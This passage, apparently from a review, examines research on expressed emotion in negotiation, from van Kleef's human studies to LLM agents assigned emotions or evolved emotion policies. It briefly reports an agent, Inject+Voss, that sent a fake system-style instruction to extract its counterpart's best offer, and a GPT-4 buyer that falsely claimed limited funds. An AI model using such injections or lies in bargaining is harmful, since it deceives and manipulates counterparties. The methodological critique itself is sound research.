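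EASI can explain the result with the take-it-or-leave-it offer. The price is final, so the recipient gains nothing by working out how far the other side might move. Anger can then affect the decision only through the recipient's emotional reaction, which can only make the deal less attractive. The counteroffers are harder to explain this way, since the recipients could still bargain. Perhaps a negative manner on video looks like hostility toward the viewer, while van Kleef's notes were clearly about the offer. The counteroffers are also better evidence that a negative manner hurts than that a positive one helps, because the neutral negotiator didn't receive the extreme demands either.

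In an experimental paper by Jeong, Minson and colleagues (2019), cited by Vaccaro and Curhan, negotiators who communicated warmly got worse economic outcomes when price was the only issue. Inference could explain this too, since a seller may take a buyer's friendly message as a sign that the buyer is keen and could pay more.

Across many experiments, negative emotion tends to increase the other side's concessions but reduce trust. Changing emotion during a negotiation may work better than keeping to one. Vaccaro and Curhan cite a 2011 study by Filipowicz, Barsade and Melwani in which negotiators who moved from positive to negative emotion won larger concessions than those who were negative throughout. They also cite evidence that people who leave one negotiation satisfied get better economic results in the next. A business that deals with the same customers every month might therefore lose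 more by annoying them than it gains on any single deal.

### Whether emotionally intelligent people bargain better

Choosing the right moment for anger takes some understanding of the other person, so we would expect people with high emotional intelligence to negotiate better. *On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence in predicting negotiation outcomes*, by Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein, combined the results of earlier studies and found that all three qualities predicted outcomes, although researchers had long believed that differences between individuals mattered little in negotiation.

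Some evidence also comes from objectively scored tests of perception. In a buyer-seller exercise, Singaporean participants who were better at recognizing posed facial expressions created more total value and claimed a larger share of it when they played the seller.

These are correlations, so other factors could explain them. People who read faces well may also be more attentive in general, and cognitive ability predicts negotiation outcomes too. The findings also don't necessarily apply to language models. A person who scores well on a test of managing emotions has usually practiced managing them with other people, but a model can have one skill without the other, as GPT-5 did on FACET.

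### Computer agents that show anger or happiness

In *The Effect of Expression of Anger and Happiness in Computer Agents*, de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch (2011) tested whether people respond to emotions expressed by a machine. They repeated van Kleef's phone negotiation with 150 participants, mostly students, who were told that they were negotiating with a computer. Some participants read the agent's emotion in a typed message, such as "I am starting to get really angry", and others saw it on an animated face. The control agent had a blank face or typed something neutral, such as "Here is my offer".

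The offers and points were equivalent to those in van Kleef's first experiment, so we can set the results side by side.

| Opponent's emotion | Points conceded to a supposed person (van Kleef) | Points conceded to a computer (de Melo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 210 | 151 |
| None | 173 | 100 |
| Happiness | 122 | 48 |

The pattern is the same, and text and faces had similar effects, but only the difference between anger and happiness was statistically significant. De Melo and colleagues describe the differences from the control agent as clear trends, both with p-values of 0.16. Based on their published averages, anger gained about 51 points more than no emotion, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −5 to 107, so it could have had no effect or doubled the concessions. An experiment would need about 105 people per group to detect a difference of this size reliably, but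 this one had 41 with the angry agent and 45 with the control.

The control agent may also not have been neutral enough. Participants rated its anger at nearly 4 on a seven-point scale, compared with about 5 for the angry agent, and its happiness at just over 2. An agent that keeps making stingy offers seems annoyed even if its messages express no emotion. Comparing the two agents may therefore understate the effect of expressing anger.

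Another problem is that de Melo and colleagues followed van Kleef in excluding anyone who reached agreement before the sixth round. This removed 24 people, spread very unevenly across six conditions that each began with 24 to 27. The group with the happy typed messages lost at most three people, while the group with the happy face lost at least eight. Random assignment keeps groups comparable only if exclusions are unrelated to the treatment, and reaching a deal early is a response to the agent.

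On average, participants conceded more to the angry agent than to the control, even though about 60% of them were originally from Asia. This doesn't fit well with the finding that Asian participants concede less to an angry person. Perhaps people don't hold machines to the same standards of politeness as other people, but the sample is too small to tell.

The agents showed the same emotion whatever the participant offered. De Melo and colleagues note that this is unrealistic, because anger at a generous offer conveys something different from anger at a stingy one. They also cite research in which people conceded more to opponents who expressed disappointment or worry, and less to those who expressed guilt. These findings give some support to the sighing buyer in EvoEmo, although the people studied thought their opponent was human.

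### A robot that reads faces

An agent can read people's emotions and adjust its offers, instead of expressing an emotion to influence them. *An Adaptive Emotion-Aware Strategy for Human-Agent Negotiation* (Keskin, Çakan and Aydoğan, 2025) describes such an agent, built at Özyeğin University in Istanbul and Delft University of Technology. It ran on Nao, a small humanoid robot, and didn't use a language model. The robot and a student had ten minutes to divide four kinds of fruit, with four pieces of each.

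Before each offer, the robot calculates how good a deal to aim for, on a scale where 1 means getting all the fruit. One part of the calculation is

target = U + a²e − (1 − a²)μΔ.

U is the value to the robot of its own last offer. The emotion score e comes from the camera and is positive for happy faces and negative for sad or angry ones. Δ measures how much the person has conceded recently, and μ is how strongly the robot imitates those concessions. The term a is how often the person changes tactics after the robot does. If the person seldom does this, the robot gives their facial expressions less weight, which protects it against people who pretend to be unhappy.

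Suppose that halfway through the negotiation, U is 0.80, a is 0.5, μ is 0.75 and Δ is 0.04. If the person is smiling and e is 0.2, the target is 0.80 + 0.05 − 0.0225, or about 0.83. If they are frowning and e is −0.2, the target is about 0.73. The robot then averages this target with a second one that depends on the time left. It therefore asks for more when people look pleased and less when they look upset, as van Kleef's students did with happy and angry buyers.

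Each of the 28 students negotiated once with this robot and once with a simpler version that responded only to time and the person's offers. Half started with the simpler version.

| | Emotion-aware robot | Simpler robot | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's score | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.042 |
| Person's score | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.302 |
| Joint score (product, as a share of the best possible) | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.096 |
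| Share of the time used | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.093 |
| Number of offers | 14.96 | 19.39 | 0.048 |

Keskin and colleagues say that the emotion-aware robot improved joint results and reached agreement faster, but neither difference is statistically significant. The improvement in the robot's own results is barely significant. Students also rated the emotion-aware robot higher for caring about their preferences, at 7.71 out of 9 compared with 6.82. This was the only significant difference among eight questions. If the robots were equally good and the answers independent, there would be about a one in three chance of finding at least one significant difference. Students rated the emotion-aware robot only slightly higher for adjusting its offers to their emotional state, at 6.61 compared with 6.29.

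Even if the gain is real, we can't attribute it to reading emotions, because the robots differed in other ways. The emotion-aware version also tracked whether its tactics worked on people, sorted those people into types such as selfish or conciliatory, and adjusted its strategy to match. It estimated their preferences and could propose a Nash offer, the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' scores.

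The Nash offer alone could explain the improvement. Each side valued the four fruits at 12, 8, 4 and 1 points apiece, and the robot's two favorites were the person's two least favorites. If each took its two favorites, both would score 0.80, whereas splitting every fruit evenly would give both 0.50. A robot that couldn't see the person's face could still find this trade from the person's offers. A better comparison would replace the facial scores with those from another participant's session and keep everything else the same. If the robot did just as well, reading emotions would not have contributed to the improvement.

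### Emotions in disputes

Language models can be used similarly with text. Rakshit, Hale and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution*, analyzed 2,025 online role-plays of a dispute over a basketball jersey. The buyer believed the seller had advertised a Kobe Bryant jersey and sent something else, while the seller believed the buyer had ordered a generic one. Each had posted a bad review of the other, and they argued over a refund, the reviews and an apology. They failed to agree in 19% of the disputes.

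GPT-4o read each message in context and divided a total weight of one among joy, anger, fear, surprise, compassion, sadness and neutral. Rakshit and colleagues averaged these weights over each conversation and tested how well they predicted participants' feelings about the result, the fairness of the process, the relationship and themselves. In a sample of 406 disputes, the emotions explained over 40% of the variation in buyers' feelings about the process and the relationship. Averaged over all four kinds of feeling and both roles, they explained 27%, compared with 11% when an older model classified each message separately.

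This is strong evidence that GPT-4o detects something important in a dispute. But the emotions weren't randomly assigned, so it isn't evidence that changing them would change the outcome. A seller who refuses any refund will make the buyer both angry and dissatisfied, even if the anger itself has no effect. The averages also cover the whole conversation, including messages written after the outcome was clear. A buyer who has just won a full refund will probably sound happy and then report being satisfied.

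The order of events is slight evidence that anger contributes to failed disputes. Buyers generally started out angrier than sellers. In disputes that failed, sellers returned the anger almost immediately, while in those that ended in agreement, sellers stayed calmer and the buyers' anger faded. Sellers who reached agreement also showed more compassion at the start. Rakshit and colleagues suggest that a mediating agent could intervene early to prevent escalation. But a seller who has already decided to refuse may write coldly from the first message, and in that case softer wording wouldn't lead to agreement.

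To separate the effect of wording from the effect of the offer, researchers could have an agent play the seller and make every buyer the same refund offers, worded compassionately for half of them and neutrally for the rest. If the compassionate version settled more disputes, the wording would be the cause.

### Language models with a chosen tone

Research on tuned affect most needs an experiment of that kind. De Melo and colleagues' agents used fixed sentences, Keskin and colleagues' robot had no language model, and GPT-4o only labelled the disputes. In September 2026, Vaccaro and Curhan still listed as an open question whether people respond to warmth and dominance from an AI agent as they would from a person. Warmth was associated with better results in their own competition between AI agents, but human counterparts may react differently. They note that some studies find that people bargain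 with AI much as they do with one another, while others find important differences.

A language model's expressions of emotion may work better than a scripted program's because a model can express anger only at poor offers and explain what is wrong with them, which makes the anger more informative. But how informative it is also depends on what people believe about the model's instructions. If customers learn that companies tell their agents to sound disappointed by every offer, they will no longer learn anything from the disappointment about how far the agent can go. In the bicycle example, p would stay at 0.9, and the seller would hold firm and somewhat resent the attempt.

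A convincing experiment would also have to be large. If anger reduced the deal rate from 80% to 70%, researchers would need about 290 people per group to detect the change reliably, nearly three times as many as they would need to detect a difference in concessions like the one de Melo and colleagues found. Vaccaro and Curhan point out that an experiment that takes months with human participants can run in hours when AI agents play both sides.

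## Bargaining between models assigned an emotion or manner

When language models play both buyer and seller, researchers can run hundreds of thousands of negotiations and assign either side any emotion. But a prompt telling a model to be angry changes the messages the other side reads, and it can also change which offers the angry model makes, accepts and refuses. If an angry buyer does badly in a simulation, its anger may have put the seller off, or the buyer may have turned down good prices. Van Kleef avoided this problem by scripting the angry buyer's offers.

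### Six emotions on each side of a sale

Luca and colleagues assigned the buyer and the seller one of six conditions each: anger, fear, sadness, surprise, happiness or neutral. They tested all 36 pairs on 350 products, from groceries to houses, with two budgets for the buyer, and ran each combination three times. This made 75,600 negotiations for each of five models, or 378,000 in all. The buyer and seller were always copies of the same model.

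Each negotiation runs as follows.

1. The buyer opens with a message that expresses interest and proposes a price.
2. The seller replies with its own price. It knows the wholesale cost and has instructions not to go below it.
3. The buyer accepts, refuses or makes a counteroffer. It knows its budget and has instructions not to exceed it.
4. GPT-4o-mini extracts the seller's price from the text and, in a separate role as judge, classes the buyer's reply as acceptance, rejection or continuation.
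5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the buyer accepts or rejects, or the rounds run out.

Agents assigned an emotion got a prompt with the emotion's name, a line of advice and an instruction to show the emotion throughout. Neutral agents got the same prompt without these three items. The assigned emotion never changed during a negotiation, as with the fixed-emotion buyers that Long and colleagues used as a baseline for EvoEmo.

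Only the buyer's replies could end a negotiation early, so the way negotiations ended tells us a lot about what the emotions did.

| Buyer's emotion | Buyer accepted | Buyer refused | Rounds ran out | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.4% | 87.2% | 12.4% | 6.1 |
| Fear | 3.5% | 54.9% | 41.6% | 13.9 |
| Sadness | 6.4% | 59.1% | 34.5% | 11.8 |
| Surprise | 13.1% | 55.7% | 31.2% | 12.7 |
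| Neutral | 15.3% | 56.9% | 27.7% | 10.6 |
| Happiness | 28.9% | 30.3% | 40.8% | 13.6 |

Sellers had no way to leave, and it was the angry buyers who refused, usually after about six rounds. This is mostly evidence that a model instructed to be angry rejects offers, rather than evidence that anger is a bad tactic.

Refusing was the right choice in half of the negotiations, because the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost. In the other half, the buyer could afford the full retail price. Assuming neither side broke its limits, neutral buyers closed only about 31% of these negotiations, while happy buyers closed 58% and angry buyers less than 1%.

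The neutral buyer is a weak baseline because it usually fails to buy something it can easily afford. The prompts don't state what the product is worth to the buyer, so we can't call every refusal a mistake. But an instruction to be happy may have helped mainly by making the model less likely to refuse. If so, a neutral agent that already bargained well would gain little from it.

### Happy, neutral and fearful buyers

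Luca and colleagues describe a trade-off between reaching agreement and getting a good price. Happy buyers closed far more deals than fearful buyers but got smaller discounts. Compared with neutral buyers, however, happy buyers faced no trade-off, because they closed more deals and also got better prices.

Happy buyers also had the highest average discount per attempt, which is the deal rate multiplied by the average discount. Multiplying averages taken across five models can mislead if the models differ a lot, so the table below shows the result for each model.

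| Model | Happy buyers | Neutral buyers | Fearful buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.2% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.7% | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.9% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.1% | 0.7% | 0.03% |

Happy buyers came first in every model, so the result doesn't depend on one unusual model, but the size of their lead varied widely. It was large in GPT-3.5 Turbo and DeepSeek-R1, whose neutral buyers closed fewer than 10% of their negotiations. Happiness added little in GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose neutral buyers closed about 20% and got better prices than happy buyers when they closed. This fits the idea that a happy prompt mostly corrects a model's tendency to refuse too often.

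All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may refuse less. The figures still mix the two budgets, and each model's figures come from multiplying averages across products priced from $6 to $12.5 million. They are good enough to rank the emotions but not to estimate how much money a happy prompt would save.

The large discounts for fearful buyers are harder to interpret. GPT-4o-mini sellers sold to these buyers at an average of 4.1% below wholesale cost, although they were instructed not to sell below cost. A buyer with the lower budget can stay within it only if the seller breaks this rule, and the resulting sale counts as a large discount. Fearful buyers closed so few deals that a few such sales could raise their average discount considerably. Sales below cost also occurred with other emotions and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, where they made up 2.7% of negotiations and nearly a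 fifth of deals, by the formula that Luca and colleagues give.

### Advice written for a seller

Another problem is that the advice attached to each emotion seems to be meant for sellers. Fearful agents had to "protect margins cautiously", and happy ones had to keep a cooperative tone "while aiming for strong margins", but a buyer has no margin to protect. Angry agents had to resist requests for a discount, which makes no sense for a buyer, who is the one asking. A buyer confused by these instructions might well refuse everything.

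The best reply to this objection is the second run, in which agents got the emotion's name without the advice. Averaged over sellers' emotions, the deal rates hardly changed:

| Buyer's emotion | With advice | Name only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Fear | 3.5% | 3.6% |
| Sadness | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| Surprise | 13.1% | 11.7% |
| Neutral | 15.3% | 15.2% |
| Happiness | 28.9% | 28.9% |

The word "anger" is evidently enough to make these models refuse. But the published results of the second run cover only deal rates, so the advice could have affected prices. A neutral buyer and a neutral seller had the same prompts in both runs, yet they closed 16.4% of negotiations in the first and 18.7% in the second. Gaps of two or three points between particular pairs of emotions are therefore weak evidence that the emotions had different effects.

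It is less certain that the messages conveyed the intended emotions. Luca and colleagues' main text reports 72% to 86% agreement between the assigned emotions and those seven readers perceived. Their appendix labels almost identical figures as agreement between people and the automated judge on whether the buyer had accepted, refused or continued. If the appendix is right, there is no published check on the emotions, and the judge misread a substantial share of the buyers' replies. Misreadings could particularly affect the results for happy buyers, since a reply such as "That sounds wonderful, could you do $90?" looks a bit like an acceptance.

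### Whether the other side responded

Sellers cut their prices about twice as much per round for angry buyers as for neutral ones, and almost three times as much as for happy ones. This appears to match van Kleef's finding that people concede more to an angry opponent and less to a happy one.

However, part of the difference may come from how long the negotiations lasted. Suppose a seller cuts the price by $100 in the first round and by half as much in each later round. If the buyer leaves after six rounds, the price has fallen by $197, or $33 per round. If the buyer stays for 14 rounds, it has fallen by $200, or $14 per round. The seller behaved the same way in both cases, but the average cut per round is more than twice as large when the buyer leaves early. Angry buyers lasted six rounds on average and happy ones nearly 14, so the comparison between them is unreliable. The averages are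 also in dollars, so a few expensive houses count for more than all the groceries combined.

Fearful and happy buyers make a better comparison because their negotiations were about equally long. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both lasted 14 rounds, and sellers cut their prices by $82,000 per round for fearful buyers and $67,000 for happy ones. Sellers also conceded faster to fearful buyers in the other four models. This is some evidence that the buyer's behavior affected the seller, but it doesn't isolate the effect of tone, because fearful buyers may also have made lower bids.

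Varying the seller's emotion provides another test. A neutral buyer's prompt stays the same whatever the seller's emotion, so any change in the buyer's decisions must be a response to what the seller wrote or charged. The discounts in the last column are averages over all buyers' completed deals.

| Seller's emotion | Deal rate with a neutral buyer | Average discount |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 27.2% | 17.5% |
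| Neutral | 16.4% | 16.0% |
| Sadness | 15.0% | 13.1% |
| Happiness | 13.5% | 9.6% |
| Fear | 12.5% | 12.0% |
| Anger | 7.6% | 7.8% |

An angry seller sold to a neutral buyer less than half as often as a neutral seller did, so the seller's emotion clearly had some effect on the buyer. But sellers who gave bigger discounts also sold more often, with a correlation of 0.88 between discount and sales rate, so buyers may have responded to the prices rather than the tone. Happy sellers made fewer sales than neutral ones, which would be odd if cheerfulness itself attracted buyers.

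Sellers that close fewer deals can still earn more per attempt if their markups are higher. Multiplying each seller's overall deal rate by its average markup over cost gives 1.9% per attempt for both surprised and happy sellers, 1.6% for neutral ones and 1.1% for angry ones. Angry agents did worst in both roles, but for different reasons. Angry buyers refused almost every offer, while angry sellers closed only about 6% of their negotiations, even though they cut their prices faster per round than any other sellers. When angry sellers did sell, their average markup was the second highest.

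### Warmth and dominance in the MIT competition

Luca and colleagues assigned their agents one-word emotions, which a company would be unlikely to use alone. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, studied prompts that people wrote to win a competition. Entrants wrote instructions for a negotiating agent, and the agents then bargained with one another. In the preliminary round, 254 agents negotiated over a used table. In the final, 197 agents negotiated over a used chair, an employment contract and a rental contract.

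The later version of the study reports 278 entrants and 180,098 negotiations. The first version, from March 2025, reported about 120,000 negotiations, roughly the number in the final alone. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), which announced the study's publication in *PNAS*, also puts the total above 180,000.

Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Each agent's prompt began with an instruction to pretend that it had never learned anything about negotiation, so that its behavior would depend on the entrant's instructions. Vaccaro and colleagues then had GPT-4.5 rate each set of instructions from 0 to 100 on warmth and dominance separately, so a prompt could score high on both. One of the researchers rated a random fifth of the prompts, and the agreement with GPT-4.5 was 0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 is perfect.

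These ratings describe the agents' prompts, but the conversations also reflected them. With dominance held constant, agents whose prompts scored 50 points higher on warmth expressed thanks about 0.15 more times and asked 0.2 more questions per message.

To relate manner to results, the researchers fitted the equation

result = β₀ + β₁ × warmth + β₂ × dominance + error.

β₁ is the difference in results that goes with one extra point of warmth when dominance stays the same. The table multiplies it by 50. For the table and the chair, the result is how far the price beat the agent's next-best option, such as a used furniture store, and a failed negotiation counts as zero. For the contracts, the result is a number of points, and an agent that reached no agreement got 500.

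| Scenario | Average result | 50 points more warmth, all negotiations | 50 points more warmth, completed deals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used table | $37 | +$6 | −$6 |
| Used chair | $28 | +$3 | −$1 |
| Employment contract | 1,634 points | +112 points | −33 points |
| Rental contract | 1,900 points | +226 points | −90 points |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the $1 loss on the chair. Warm agents got better results overall because they reached agreement more often. In the first version, Vaccaro and colleagues reported that, in completed deals, warm agents claimed less and dominant agents claimed more. The later figures show the same result for warm agents in three of the four scenarios, but for dominant agents only in the chair and employment contract scenarios.

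Warmth didn't help the two sides find better trades either. Across all rental negotiations, a 50-point increase in warmth was associated with a combined score about 520 points higher, but among completed deals there was no significant difference.

Warm agents may give money away in return for agreement, but the same figures could arise even if they don't. Suppose a cold agent closes six of ten negotiations and gains $60 in each. A warm agent gains the same $60 in those six and also closes two harder ones for $20 each. The warm agent averages only $50 per deal, although it earns $400 in total and the cold agent earns $360. Comparing completed deals puts the warm agent at a disadvantage because its average includes difficult deals that the cold agent lost. The same problem inflates the average discounts of Luca and colleagues' fearful buyers, because a buyer that accepts only excellent prices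 will have an excellent average however many deals it loses.

### Why the competition shows only an association

Each agent negotiated with every other agent in both roles, so easier opponents or roles can't explain the warm agents' results. But the researchers didn't assign warmth at random, so something else in those agents' prompts could explain them. People who know a lot about negotiation may write warmer instructions and also include better advice on preparation, opening offers and when to leave.

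An agent called Therapist 2.0 did well on deals, value and satisfaction. Its instructions included "You aren't a negotiator, you're a therapist", but according to MIT Sloan, they also told it to use what it had learned from listening to get "every drop of value" out of the deal. We can't tell whether its success came from the rapport, the questions or the push for value. A proper test would add a few warm sentences to a random half of the same prompts and run the competition again.

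Other features of the prompts clearly mattered more than warmth. In the rental negotiations, the agents' average scores ranged from 1,378 to 2,460 points, and warmth and dominance together explained only about 1% of the variation between individual results. The overall winner, NegoMate, wrote out an analysis of its goals, limits and likely trades before each negotiation. Another agent, Inject+Voss, sent its counterpart a message that looked like a system instruction, telling it to list its best and final offer and promising that the answer would stay hidden. This tactic would be unlikely to work on a person. Inject+Voss was among the best agents at claiming value, but its counterparts were among the least satisfied.

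After receiving feedback on the first round, the 157 people who entered both rounds made their agents colder and more dominant, on average, for the final, so they don't seem to have expected warmth to help.

### Satisfied agents and satisfied people

Counterparts of warm agents also reported higher satisfaction, but these counterparts were models filling in a questionnaire. Across all the chair negotiations, satisfaction averaged about 5 and was 0.25 points higher with 50 points more warmth. Among completed deals, the difference was only 0.01. The agents were satisfied if they got a deal, and the other side's warmth hardly mattered beyond that. It would probably matter more to people who had spent half an hour with a rude negotiator.

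Vaccaro and colleagues checked the questionnaire against people's ratings of negotiations in a separate study. A model read each transcript from the person's point of view and predicted how the person had rated the experience. Across 228 cases, the predicted and actual ratings correlated at 0.58, which means they shared about a third of their variance. This suggests that a model can partly tell from a transcript how satisfied someone was, but it doesn't establish that people would be more willing to make a deal with a warm agent.

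The competition also had people negotiate with the agents, which could have tested this. The first version reports that 259 people had completed 1,550 negotiations, but the researchers wanted at least 100 for each agent, or almost 20,000 in total for the agents in the final. The later version covers only bargaining between agents and leaves bargaining with people to future research.

Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth "may matter less when the power imbalance is extreme", because a side with very poor alternatives may stay even if the other is cold. Sinaceur and Tiedens found that people's responses to anger similarly depended on their alternatives. The agents in the competition all had something to fall back on, so leaving was a realistic option.

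### Insults and feigned desperation

Earlier experiments that gave only one side a persona seem to favor a very different manner. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) introduced a platform called NegotiationArena and used it to pit GPT-4 against itself in three games. The first player never had a persona. The second had no persona, was told to beg and fake desperation, or was told to be cunning and insult its opponent. Each pair played each game 80 times. Feigned desperation raised the second player's payoff by 20%.

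The clearest results come from a game in which the first player has $100 to share. The players can exchange proposals for several rounds, and both get nothing if they don't agree. Without a persona, the second player almost never got more than half. The insulting player got the larger share in 82% of the games that didn't end in a tie, but its average payoff was about $49, the same as with no persona, because games without agreement cancelled out its gains. For example, a player who gets $70 in seven games out of ten and nothing in the other three would average $49. The 82% win rate makes insults look much more effective than they were because it leaves out ties, including games in which both players got nothing.

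The first player had to agree to every unequal split, so the second player's persona did influence the first player. But the persona changed what the second player asked for as well as its tone. In one example, the plain player offers $50, and the insulting player responds by mocking the plain player's negotiation skills and asking for $60. Without a persona, GPT-4 tended to settle for an even split, but a polite player that asked for $60 might have got it too.

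The other examples have the same problem. In a game about selling an object, one insulting buyer opened with a bid of 10 when the object had cost the seller 40 to produce. In a related set of games, the final price correlated at 0.72 with the first price either side named, so the very low bid could have helped with or without the insult. A desperate buyer pleaded that its funds were "so limited", when the game had given it 100 units to spend. The plea was a false claim about its budget as well as a display of emotion, and a seller who believed it would have reason to lower the price even without sympathy.

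Admitting desperation to a human seller could easily backfire, since a desperate buyer will probably pay more. GPT-4's generosity may reflect its training to help people who ask for it. Bianchi and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4 from late 2023, so the result is mainly of historical interest, and a current model might be less generous.

### Separating tone from decisions

Anger did badly in Luca and colleagues' simulations but won concessions for van Kleef's scripted buyer. The results are compatible because van Kleef's buyer couldn't walk out. With angry buyers, prices in Luca and colleagues' simulations also fell quickly for about six rounds, and then the buyers refused.

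The MIT competition is closer to the human experiments in which both sides negotiated freely and anger reduced trust and value. One agent, The Art of the Deal, was told to use "ruthless tactics" and ignore fairness. MIT Sloan reports that other agents routinely walked away from it. In NegotiationArena, the insulting model won larger shares, but more games failed. Its gains differ from the finding by Steinel and colleagues that people don't concede to anger directed at them personally, though the model may have got more because it demanded more.

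To separate the two effects, let R(t, d) be a buyer's average gain when its messages have tone t and a model with emotion d decides what to bid, accept and refuse. The total effect of an angry prompt then splits into two parts:

R(angry, angry) − R(neutral, neutral) = [R(angry, neutral) − R(neutral, neutral)] + [R(angry, angry) − R(angry, neutral)].

The first bracket is the effect of an angry tone on the seller when the buyer still makes decisions neutrally. The second is the effect of anger on the buyer's own decisions. Experiments with scripted buyers measure something close to the first. The simulations by Luca and colleagues measure the sum of the two, so nearly all of their angry buyers could fail even if sellers responded to anger by lowering their prices.

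The parts would be easy to measure separately with models. A neutral model would choose each bid and decide whether to accept offers, and a second model would rewrite its messages in an angry tone without changing the price or any factual claim. Comparing the results with those from neutral rewrites would give the first bracket, the effect of tone. Replacing the neutral model with an angry one, while keeping the rewritten messages angry, would give the second, the effect of anger on decisions.

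The same method would show whether happy buyers succeed because of their cheerfulness. A simpler check would be to also instruct neutral buyers to accept the best available price within their budget before the rounds run out. If they then closed as many deals as happy buyers at similar prices, a developer could get the benefit of the happy prompt without having the model display emotion.

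## Bargaining agents that learn which emotion to express

Luca and colleagues gave each agent one emotion for a whole negotiation, but a skilled negotiator might start out friendly and turn cold after a poor offer. Several projects have therefore trained emotion policies, which pick an emotion at each turn. Comparing such an agent with one that picks emotions at random shows whether it gains from choosing its emotions well or from any change of manner. Training might also have improved its bargaining in ways that have little to do with emotion, and checking this requires a second comparison, with an agent trained without emotions.

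Yunbo Long of the University of Cambridge led five of the six main projects, and four of those five use the same set of synthetic debt cases. Language models play both sides in nearly all of this work, so it provides little evidence of how people would respond.

### How EvoEmo evolves a policy

EvoEmo, the system behind the sighing bicycle buyer, uses seven emotional states: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral. Its policy is a transition matrix, a table of 49 probabilities. Each row covers one emotion the buyer might currently be in and gives the chance of moving to each of the seven states at the next turn. Long and colleagues improve these tables with a procedure modelled on natural selection.

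1. The program creates 20 policies, each with a matrix and a collection of random emotion sequences, such as neutral, sad, sad, surprised.
2. A buyer negotiates under each policy. At every turn, the program draws an emotion from the matrix and adds a line such as "You feel angry" to the buyer's prompt.
3. Each policy earns a reward that depends on the price and the length of the negotiation.
4. The best quarter of the policies survive unchanged. The program picks parents for the rest, favoring policies with high rewards.
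5. Crossover cuts two parents' sequences at a random point and joins the start of one to the end of the other.
6. Mutation replaces some of the emotions with random ones.
7. The program updates each matrix to fit its new sequences and returns to step 2, for five generations in all.

The update in step 7 mostly involves counting how often one emotion follows another. If sadness appears ten times in a policy's sequences and neutral follows it six times, the estimated probability of moving from sadness to neutral is (6 + 0.1) / (10 + 0.7), or 0.57. The added 0.1 and 0.7 keep every probability above zero. The new entry is 70% of the old one plus 30% of the estimate, so a probability that started at one in seven would rise to 0.27.

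The reward is zero if the negotiation fails. Otherwise it is

R = αb / (1 + log e),

where b is the buyer's saving as a share of the gap between the asking price and the seller's cost, e is the number of rounds, and α is a constant. Suppose the mountain bike's asking price is $1,200 and its cost to the seller is $800. With α at 1, a price of $950 after six rounds earns 0.22, while $1,000 after three rounds earns 0.24. The procedure would favor the quicker deal, although it costs the buyer $50 more.

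Each draw from the matrix depends only on the buyer's last emotion. A sad buyer is as likely to turn angry after a generous offer as after an insulting one. The model that writes the messages is given the whole conversation, but the policy doesn't respond to the seller, so the emotions it picks convey little about any particular offer.

### Tests against familiar opponents

Long and colleagues tested EvoEmo on 20 sales of used goods, vehicles and rental housing. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 each played buyer and seller, which made nine pairings. The sellers had no emotional instructions, while the buyers had either none, one fixed emotion, or an evolved policy.

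Evolved buyers saved the most in all nine pairings. They reached agreement almost every time, and in fewer rounds than the others. Buyers with a fixed negative emotion often got better prices than buyers with no emotion, but their talks failed more often than those of buyers with positive emotions. As sellers, GPT-5-mini conceded more to anger and disgust, DeepSeek conceded more to sadness and fear, and Gemini hardly responded to any fixed emotion.

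Long and colleagues tested each policy against the same opponents it had evolved against. The published algorithm takes a single product as its input, so the policies were probably evolved on the same products too. The buyers with no emotion or a fixed one were not tuned to either. Since different sellers respond to different emotions, a policy tuned to DeepSeek might do poorly against GPT-5-mini. Evolving policies against one seller and testing them against another would show whether this happens.

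There was no random-emotion control either, but two additional experiments give some idea of what such a control might have shown. The first tracks the policies across generations.

| Generations | Buyer's savings | Deal rate | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.4% | 90% | 9.5 |
| 3 | 35.4% | 99% | 7.1 |
| 5 | 41.7% | 100% | 6.0 |
| 10 | 40.1% | 100% | 5.5 |

After one generation the emotions are still close to random, so the rise from 11.4% to 41.7% suggests that evolution found something better than random emotions. But the improvement may have come from the temperature settings in each policy, which control how random the model's output is. In the other experiment, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1.0 increased savings from 18.1% to 41.5%. Long and colleagues say in one place that the temperature controls the wording and in another that it controls the changes of emotion. If it controls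 the wording, much of the gain could be unrelated to emotion. If it controls the changes of emotion, less predictable emotions got better prices, which is an argument for varying the emotions rather than choosing them carefully.

A fairer baseline would optimize the neutral buyer as much as the emotional one. Researchers could evolve sequences of unemotional instructions, such as "be brief" or "ask a question", with the same population size and number of generations. If those buyers saved as much, the savings would be due to the search rather than to emotion.

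### A random control with two baselines

*EmoDebt* (Long, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar matrix to a creditor who negotiates with a debtor over how soon the debtor will repay a loan. The program uses Bayesian optimization instead of breeding policies. It fits a statistical model that predicts the reward of matrices it hasn't tried, then tries the most promising ones. GPT-5 wrote the 100 synthetic cases.

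This project did include a random control and a creditor that used the starting matrix without learning. The last column shows the agreed repayment time divided by the creditor's target, so lower is better for the creditor. GPT-4o-mini played both sides.

| Creditor | Deal rate | Repayment time ÷ target |
|---|---|---|
| No emotional instructions | 88.2% | 8.3 |
| Random emotions | 72.8% | 3.6 |
| Starting matrix, no learning | 83.4% | 10.2 |
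| Learned emotions | 99.7% | 1.7 |

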